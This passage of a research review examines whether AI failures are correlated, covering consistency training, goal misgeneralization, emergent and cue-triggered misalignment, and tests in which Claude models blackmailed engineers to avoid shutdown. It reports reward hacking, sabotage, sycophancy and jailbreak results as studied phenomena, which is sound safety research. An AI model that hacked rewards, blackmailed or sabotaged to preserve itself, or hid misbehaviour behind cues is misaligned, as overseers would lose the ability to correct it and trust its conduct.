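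The spreading still matters to someone who uses the model. Random errors divide probability among many wrong solutions, so the correct solution can be the most likely one even if it has only half the probability. A false rule concentrates the probability of error on one wrong solution. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most likely token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. If a model adopts the false rule, its errors will recur on every problem the rule covers. That would be a correlation across contexts, but Krestnikov measured probabilities and accuracy, not whether errors coincide.

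The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% when the choice of wrong answer was unpredictable, and 43% to 45% when it depended on one digit in the problem, a rule that a model can learn. Even then, the correct answer stayed more likely than the wrong answer the rule picked, so the lower share may only mean that the model was less confident in the correct answer.

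The models still favored the truth over one false rule, which made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong. The correct share there was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models were also tiny and trained on artificial text, but the main result held when he swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, such as "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models then preferred the true paragraph in slightly under half of the pairs. Pretraining therefore seems to remove scattered errors more readily than shared ones.

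### Less variety after post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each training stage. The study used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from every stage, and collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks.

One version, Think, first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. This stage removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety, and later stages changed little. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost variety more gradually, but ended up with about as little. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average. Telling Think to answer without reasoning did not restore its variety, so the loss comes from what the model learned,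 not the format of its answers.

Less variety does not necessarily mean more repeated errors, because correct answers to the same problem also look alike. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a majority vote over 16 answers added 24 percentage points to the pretrained model's accuracy and only 0.4 to Think's. But Think was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model. Every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, leaving 3% to 6% that it never solved. Those problems account for at most a seventh of the pretrained model's failure rate on single attempts, but between two fifths and six sevenths of Think's. Training removed scattered errors but left the number of never-solved problems about the same.

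Two other results suggest that the remaining errors became more correlated between runs. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and a model trained only by reinforcement learning were both about 49% accurate, but voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the other model. On HumanEval, a programming test, Think passed more often than Instruct on a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but it failed all 16 attempts on 4.3% of the problems, compared with 1.8% for Instruct. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so those percentages represent seven problems and three.

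Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This included the pretrained model, which had lost no variety, so a misconception that is common in the training text is enough to make the wrong answer the most likely one. Karouzos and colleagues argue that lost variety amplifies the error because the models converge on the misconception, but post-training can at most worsen a problem the pretrained model already has.

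### Splitting the training between several models

Reinforcement learning can make a model's majority vote worse even while improving its single answers. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) showed this in *Adapter Thickets* with four small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,000 mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. They then took a majority vote over 160 answers to each test problem.

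During training, the error correlation between answers to the same problem rose in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.28 to 0.46, while accuracy on single answers rose from 30.0% to 38.9%. The vote's accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 58.5% a quarter of the way through, then fell to 51.5%.

A higher error correlation does not by itself explain why the vote got worse. Llama's accuracy and error correlation imply that a rerun would succeed after about 22% of failures early in training and 21% at the end, so a failure became hardly more likely to repeat. These figures are rough because they combine five tests. The vote also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 30% of attempts and gives no single wrong answer on more than 10%, so the vote is right. If training raises the correct answer to 35% but one wrong answer to 50%,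 a single attempt is more likely to be correct, but the vote is now wrong.

The problems that a model never solved in 160 attempts give more direct evidence. After training, their share rose in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four models on mathematics and programming, and stayed level in the other. For the smallest model, it rose from 27.8% to 34.2% on programming tests. Some scattered errors had therefore become repeated ones. The models probably rarely solved many of the newly unsolved problems before training, since a single success in 160 attempts counts as solved.

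Williams and colleagues tried to keep the disagreement by dividing the 2,000 problems at random among up to 16 adapters. Each adapter trained on its own part of the data, with its share of the training budget, and contributed an equal number of the 160 votes. They call the result a thicket. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy on mathematics.

| Model | Untrained | One adapter, fully trained | One adapter, stopped early | 16 adapters |
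|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.3% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

Thickets of every size did better under voting than the fully trained adapter on every model. They beat the untrained model in only 9 of 16 comparisons, so splitting mostly prevents training from doing damage. Part of the benefit comes from training each adapter for less time. A single adapter stopped after the same number of steps did as well as thickets of two or four adapters, and only the larger thickets clearly beat it. Dividing the problems by subject worked no better than dividing them at random.

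The damage also grows with the number of votes. With 16 votes, the fully trained adapters did about as well on average as the untrained models, but with 160 they were 2.6 points behind. Extra votes help less when they repeat answers the model has already given.

### Training on the majority answer

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem only if someone has supplied the correct one. Without that answer, developers can sample several answers from the model and reward it for giving the most common one. This trains the model for sampling consistency, but it seems likely to entrench mistakes, because the model gets the reward even when the most common answer is wrong.

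*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that wrong labels do much less harm than this suggests. A training step combines the adjustments from many problems, often 256, into one change to the whole model. At common batch sizes, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels do.

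The argument rests on how arrows add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions add up to an arrow of length about 10, while a hundred that point the same way add up to 100. If correct labels share a direction and wrong ones do not, a large enough batch drowns out the errors, however common they are. If the wrong labels do share a direction, the misdirection in a large batch settles, relative to the correct signal, at

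ε × (size of errors / size of signal) × √(alignment of errors / alignment of signal),

where ε is the fraction of problems with a wrong label, "size" is the typical length of one problem's arrow, and "alignment" is the average cosine between the arrows of two problems. No batch size removes this remainder.

Wilson and colleagues tested the argument by corrupting correct labels in two ways. They swapped right and wrong either at random or, for the same proportion of labels, by length, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They then scored how closely the resulting direction of training matched the direction under correct labels, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

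| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 are sampling error.) Random flips only weaken the signal. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its strength and doesn't change its direction.

Majority voting behaved like random flips. In all five models tested, the direction matched that of correct labels to within the margin of error, and errors on different problems were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. In a training run on Qwen3-4B, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems before training. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. None of the 66 had a label in training, so the improvement came from practice on other problems.

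This is good evidence against one route to correlated failure, in which wrong majority answers on different problems reinforce a common fault. It is weaker evidence about repeated errors on a single problem. During majority-vote training, the share of answers that matched the majority exceeded the share that were correct by 9 points at first and by 15 points later. With correct labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. Wrong majorities were therefore growing, as the original worry predicts. On a test of 500 problems, the majority vote over 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training, and 84.5% after training on correct labels.

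Wilson and colleagues studied short runs and trained only one model. They expect majority voting to fail where many problems share an error, such as a widespread misconception. Krestnikov's models failed to filter out the false rules, which are errors of this kind.

### Seven methods and four faults

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports the broadest test of consistency training so far. The two AISI researchers tested how such training affects models that already misbehave. They used 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that it can be studied. They made these from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

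Five of their methods produce new training examples from the model's own answers.

| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The answer it finds most probable out of three |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers made with different ways of choosing tokens, as ranked by a separate small model |
| Multi-view | Its plain answer, if this agrees with an answer it gives step by step or as structured data |
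| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a first draft |
| Self-rewarding | Its answer, with its own score from 0 to 5 written in front |

The other two methods pair a clean prompt, which asks a plain question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue that might mislead the model, such as a user's wrong guess. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. Both methods aim for framing consistency, as multi-view does with answer formats. Self-confidence is closer to sampling consistency, and self-refinement and self-rewarding try to make a model's answers agree with its own judgement of them.

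The model organisms had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, a model writes a program that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy** appeared after training on about 20 problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. The model then also confirmed wrong ones.
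- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant clue. These models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

Africa and Mani measured how often each model showed its fault, applied one of the methods, and measured again. They report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682, because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each and the total counts only 80 for the two together. In the table below, the second column covers all seven methods. The changes are in percentage points and leave out the 70-billion-parameter models. The last column gives a control in which the model trained on one of its own answers to each prompt.

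| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five answer-based methods | ACT | BCT | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

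Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, made no overall difference to spurious correlations, and seldom reduced sycophancy. The large effects of ACT and BCT call for caution, since a model that has lost most of its abilities may stop hacking rewards because it no longer can. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on the general knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

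The sycophancy result is also less general than it looks. Africa and Mani report that the answer-based methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, but changed it by −0.2 points in the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The average increase over all five models of this size was about 4 points. The base model's increase accounts for nearly all of that average, so the net change across the other four must have been small. The count of runs may also exaggerate the effect, because it groups any runs that showed no change with the increases. Africa and Mani still advise caution, because developers often start from base models and may apply consistency training before any other post-training.

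### Why the faults responded differently

Several of the methods choose one answer from a group, and Africa and Mani prove when this makes misaligned answers more common. In their setup, the method samples k answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random answer, and increasing k never lowers the risk. If η never rises with the score, selection lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, and if η is constant, selection has no effect on the risk.

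Suppose a model is confident in half its answers, and that 30% of its confident answers and 10% of its hesitant ones are sycophantic, so 20% of all its answers are. If the model trains on the most confident of every three answers, it will use a hesitant one only when all three are hesitant, which happens one time in eight. Then 27.5% of the training answers are sycophantic (7/8 × 30% + 1/8 × 10%).

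This mechanism seems to have mattered little in the experiments. In most cases η varied by less than 10 points between the lowest- and highest-scoring answers. For reward hacking, training on a single candidate, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing from up to 16. Plain self-training also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as much as most answer-based methods did. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the whole set of training answers away from what the model would normally write, whichever candidate the method picks. They add that a complete causal account is still missing.

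The paper gives selection a larger role in sycophancy, because plain self-training did not increase it. The paper's own results make this doubtful. The two methods that increased sycophancy most, self-refinement (+7.8 points) and self-rewarding (+6.0), do not choose between candidates, while diverse decoding, which does, slightly reduced it. In direct comparisons with plain self-training, only multi-view had a statistically significant effect, and only barely. The cause of the increase is still unknown.

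Africa and Mani suggest a broader explanation: consistency training weakens brittle faults, which come and go as conditions change, and strengthens stable ones. They found that sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The training answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a difference between two models only indirectly measures how stable a fault is within one model. The explanation would be more convincing if someone first measured the stability of a new fault and then predicted how consistency training would affect it.

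In all ten runs with the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more stably. The ten runs come from only two models with five methods each, so they are weak evidence about size.

The same reversal explains why the paper gives two figures for diverse decoding, its most effective answer-based method against reward hacking. Reward hacking fell by an average of 27.7 points over 25 runs with the smaller models, and by 21.5 points over 27 runs. The 27 runs appear to include one with each of the two 70-billion-parameter models. If both averages are right, reward hacking rose by about 56 points on average in those two runs.

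Africa and Mani show that consistency training can make a fault more or less common, but none of these experiments measured whether the remaining failures are more correlated. If reward hacking falls from 76% to 50% of answers, the model might now hack on half of its attempts at each task, or on every attempt at half the tasks.

### When the starting behaviour is good

Earlier experiments with ACT and BCT had gone much better. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no deliberately added faults. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their MMLU scores. BCT also made jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it, much less successful. On one set of harmful requests,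 their success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

These methods copy whatever the model does on the clean prompt. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were plainly worded but answered when they were disguised, so the behaviour it learned to copy was always safe. They warn that without such a filter the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani attribute their opposite result on sycophancy to this copying, because their models were already sycophantic and often answered clean prompts sycophantically.

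That explanation fits how the method works, but it may be incomplete. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no user opinion to agree with. The loss of ability after ACT and BCT could also have made their models worse at noticing a user's mistake.

Even a model that performs well before training gets some questions wrong when the user suggests no answer. Irpan and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier training against sycophancy partly because theirs also enforces consistency on these questions. There, the training succeeds if the model gives the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests. Errors that used to appear only with some wordings then appear with all of them, even if the model makes no more errors than before when the user suggests nothing.

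Irpan and colleagues also note that a model might learn to ignore too much. A finding from October 2026 supports this concern. Such training weakens the effect of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, so a user who offers the right answer is less able to talk the model out of a mistake.

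## How a failure learned in one setting spreads to others

A model that repeats an error on one question won't necessarily fail on others. Failures in very different contexts must share a cause if they are to coincide. The simplest candidate is a trait or goal that drives the model's behaviour in all those contexts. For example, a coding agent that has learned to do whatever finishes the task will probably also overstep its permissions when it handles email or money.

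This mechanism produces the all-or-nothing world in the example of 100 training runs. Real models are less extreme because a fault can spread to many settings and still affect some more than others.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Some early evidence came from agents that play simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to a random reachable spot, the agent generally ignored it and competently navigated to the end of the level.

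Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or dies has a capability failure instead. In the original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward, so training could not distinguish between them, and going right seems easier to learn.

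Other games gave similar results. In one maze game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though spare keys earned nothing.

These faults recurred in agents trained from different random starting points. An evaluator who doesn't know which goal an agent has learned should therefore use evidence from one level to update what they expect on all the others.

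A single success is weak evidence that an agent pursues the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it 55.5% of the time, an agent that pursues the coin always gets it, and the evaluator starts with even odds, then one success raises the chance that the agent pursues the coin to 64%. Reaching 95% takes successes on five different levels. Seeing the agent pass a coin within easy reach just once would show that it doesn't pursue the coin.

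The correction generalized as readily as the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. A few varied examples made "go right" a worse rule than "get the coin".

Even this simple agent did not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that its two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin.

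### From insecure code to harmful advice

In language models, a fault can spread much further from the setting where it was learned. Africa and Mani's models with emergent misalignment had learned from risky financial advice, but researchers first found the effect in models trained on computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer consisted solely of code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

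The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded answers that made no sense. About 20% of the rest were misaligned, compared with none before the training. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models.

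Most of GPT-4o's answers therefore stayed normal, which limits how far one failure predicts another. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a copy of GPT-4o has had this training. The chance of a misaligned answer to the next question is then 10%. After seeing one such answer, the evaluator would know that the model had the training, but the chance of a misaligned answer to a different question would rise only to 20%. The formula for error correlation across contexts gives 0.11 here. With GPT-4.1's rate of 50%, it would give 0.33, still far below the 1 of the all-or-nothing world.

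The effect depends on more than the content of the code. Betley and colleagues saw no similar misalignment when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They suggest that the intention the answers seem to reveal matters too. Training on number sequences also produced misalignment. A model instructed to be evil had written the sequences, which often included 666 and 911. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

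They consider this a different kind of failure from goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent heads for the same place in every level, while the harmful answers cover many subjects and serve no apparent goal.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Bad examples in real training data will usually be mixed with many good ones, and developers can add more good ones later. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that both remedies work on ordinary test questions but can leave the fault in place for prompts that resemble the bad examples.

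| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Under 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0 | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
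| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | A note about preparing a class | 7.1% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The fault had spread beyond poisoned recipes to other subjects, but only ones related to fish.

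Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing the two. The remaining rate with the cue, 0.41%, was still about ten times the rate without it. An evaluator who used only ordinary questions would pass every model in the table, and asking more questions of the same kind would hardly help.

A third remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They remove it after training, hoping the behaviour will disappear too. It often does on ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues told a model trained this way that it was "a direct, honest assistant", it gave misaligned answers again. That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

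The cue can work even when it means the opposite of the training instruction. One set of training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked their own name in that format. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this, but repeating the instruction in the test brought the rate close to 100%. Telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the name back in a substantial share of answers. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", training runs of the same recipe differed greatly, unlike in CoinRun. Some never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

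*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar split in more realistic training. A model that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Ordinary chat training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but not when the model worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour.

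Inoculation prompting may work better in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they added the exact inoculation prompt from training back to the general test questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under two similar prompts. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way when the researchers repeated the comparison with a longer prompt.

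### One character or several

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training a model on such code would make it more likely to adopt a malicious character. If the model adopted that character completely, how it behaves and how it describes itself should change together.

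They do so only after some kinds of training. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data, and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times per question. The researchers also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

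| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the rest inverted personas. The same division appeared when they showed each model its own answer beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The one trained on insecure code picked its very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its harmless ones 97% of the time. Asking a model about itself would therefore expose only three of these six faults.

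In every model, more questions also got a harmful answer at least once in ten runs than in a single run, so each model answered some questions harmfully on some runs but not on others. A model can therefore have a broad harmful tendency and still have low sampling consistency.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misbehaviour weakens as prompts get further from the training data. If the model had switched to a new character, one would expect it to behave badly almost everywhere. The researchers measured a prompt's distance in the original model, before any harmful training, by how much its pattern of activity in the middle layers differs in direction from the average pattern for the training data.

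They then trained the models on harmful data and tested them on 822 questions from real users that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Closer questions received more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the noise, so distance predicts the answer to a single question less well than −0.73 suggests.

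An evaluator could use this result to choose which contexts to test. A model could fail in a context close to the training data and pass in a distant one, so neither outcome would be a good guide to the other.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models. Olmo 3.1's correlation was −0.66, almost the same as after harmful training (−0.65). The other three models did differ between the two conditions, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

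Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against a single internal cause. Earlier work had found that different kinds of harmful training push a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In Olmo 3.1, they found this for medical and financial advice, where the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

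Format accounts for part of the difference. Rewriting the same training content in another form, such as turning medical advice into program code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

Small changes to a prompt also had large effects. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used, which left the meaning almost unchanged. Across these variants, a model's average harm score on the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. These models had broad faults and very little framing consistency. Testing each question with only one wording could easily give a misleading result.

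### Different kinds of harm

The eight questions give a single rate of misaligned answers, which can hide differences in what a model does wrong. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, distinguished eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, excluding those on the same subject as the training data.

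Each change is measured as a share of the largest possible increase in misbehavior, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The average change was 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 after training on harmless answers, in most cases to the same prompts.

Among pairs of models with the same rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Gemma 4 31B changed by only 0.08 overall but by 0.43 on deception.

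A single combination of behaviours that changed together also accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Deception and help with weapons followed this shared pattern least closely.

Before this calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation was mostly differences between the eight models. The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B. A model that is easily corrupted in one respect therefore tends to be easily corrupted in most others. This would raise the error correlation across contexts for an evaluator who does not know which model is under test. The calculation does not show that the eight kinds of misbehaviour share a cause inside any one model.

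Some of the differences may also reflect lost ability. Ministral's scores on ordinary ability tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points, and a less able model may give more false answers without any change in character. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the results don't show how much repeat runs would differ.

### Good behaviour carries over unevenly

Developers want the same mechanism to spread good conduct learned in a few situations to all others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now several generations old.

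The tests put the model in a dilemma where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate at which Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
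| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on these tests but differed outside them. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, while the model trained to give advice did best of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas before its release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

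Training directly on the test situations therefore weakened the link between failing the test and failing elsewhere. A low blackmail rate would have been some evidence of good behaviour in other contexts before this training, but afterwards it mostly reflected practice on the same kind of dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it. The advice data supports this, because its effect depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, so the subject of the conversations does not fully explain the effect. But rewriting can improve both the reasoning in an answer and the conduct it recommends, so this comparison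 cannot separate their effects.

Anthropic also trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although Anthropic had not written the stories to resemble the tests. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and the good behaviour learned there did not fully carry over to work as an agent. Chat training stopped working at the same boundary for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Adding tool descriptions to the training prompts substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tasks did not need the tools. The AI's name could also affect whether good behaviour carried over, as Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in the test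 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), where he wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best after trying many variants of the training data. Training can transfer widely, but developers cannot assume that it will because it worked in the situations they trained on.

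### Whether consistency causes the spread

In the experiments with insecure code and harmful advice, researchers tested each trained model on many unrelated prompts, so the results show faults spreading within a single model. They do not show that greater consistency caused the spread. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) measured consistency before and after harmful training and found that it fell.

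Four models played 100 characters and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times at a temperature of 0.1, where answers should vary little. After training on insecure code, the models' measure of stability was 75% lower on average, which means repeated ratings varied about four times as much. The models also gave more harmful answers to the usual eight questions.

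Much of the instability came from additional training of any kind, since training on secure code lowered the measure by 60%. But training on insecure code caused larger jumps. After it, the highest and lowest of GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before the additional training. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format, so it could still follow the instructions.

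Broad misbehaviour can therefore appear while sampling consistency falls. The evidence is indirect, because Costa and Vicente measured the stability of ratings given in character, not of harmful answers. It also doesn't show whether a model that became more consistent after learning a fault would show that fault in more settings. Africa and Mani's consistency training comes closest to a test, but they measured how often faults appeared, not how widely they spread. A direct test would train copies of one misaligned model to different levels of consistency while keeping their overall failure rates equal, then compare how often their failures coincide across unrelated tasks.

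## Whether models that fail one alignment test fail the others

A fault that spreads through a model's behaviour should lower its scores on several alignment tests. To look for such faults, researchers have given many tests to many models and checked whether models that do badly on one test also do badly on the others. Two large studies from 2026 found that they do, but the link was strong in one and weak in the other. Both studies compare the average scores of different models, so they don't show that one model's failures occur together.

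### One factor behind 37 behaviours

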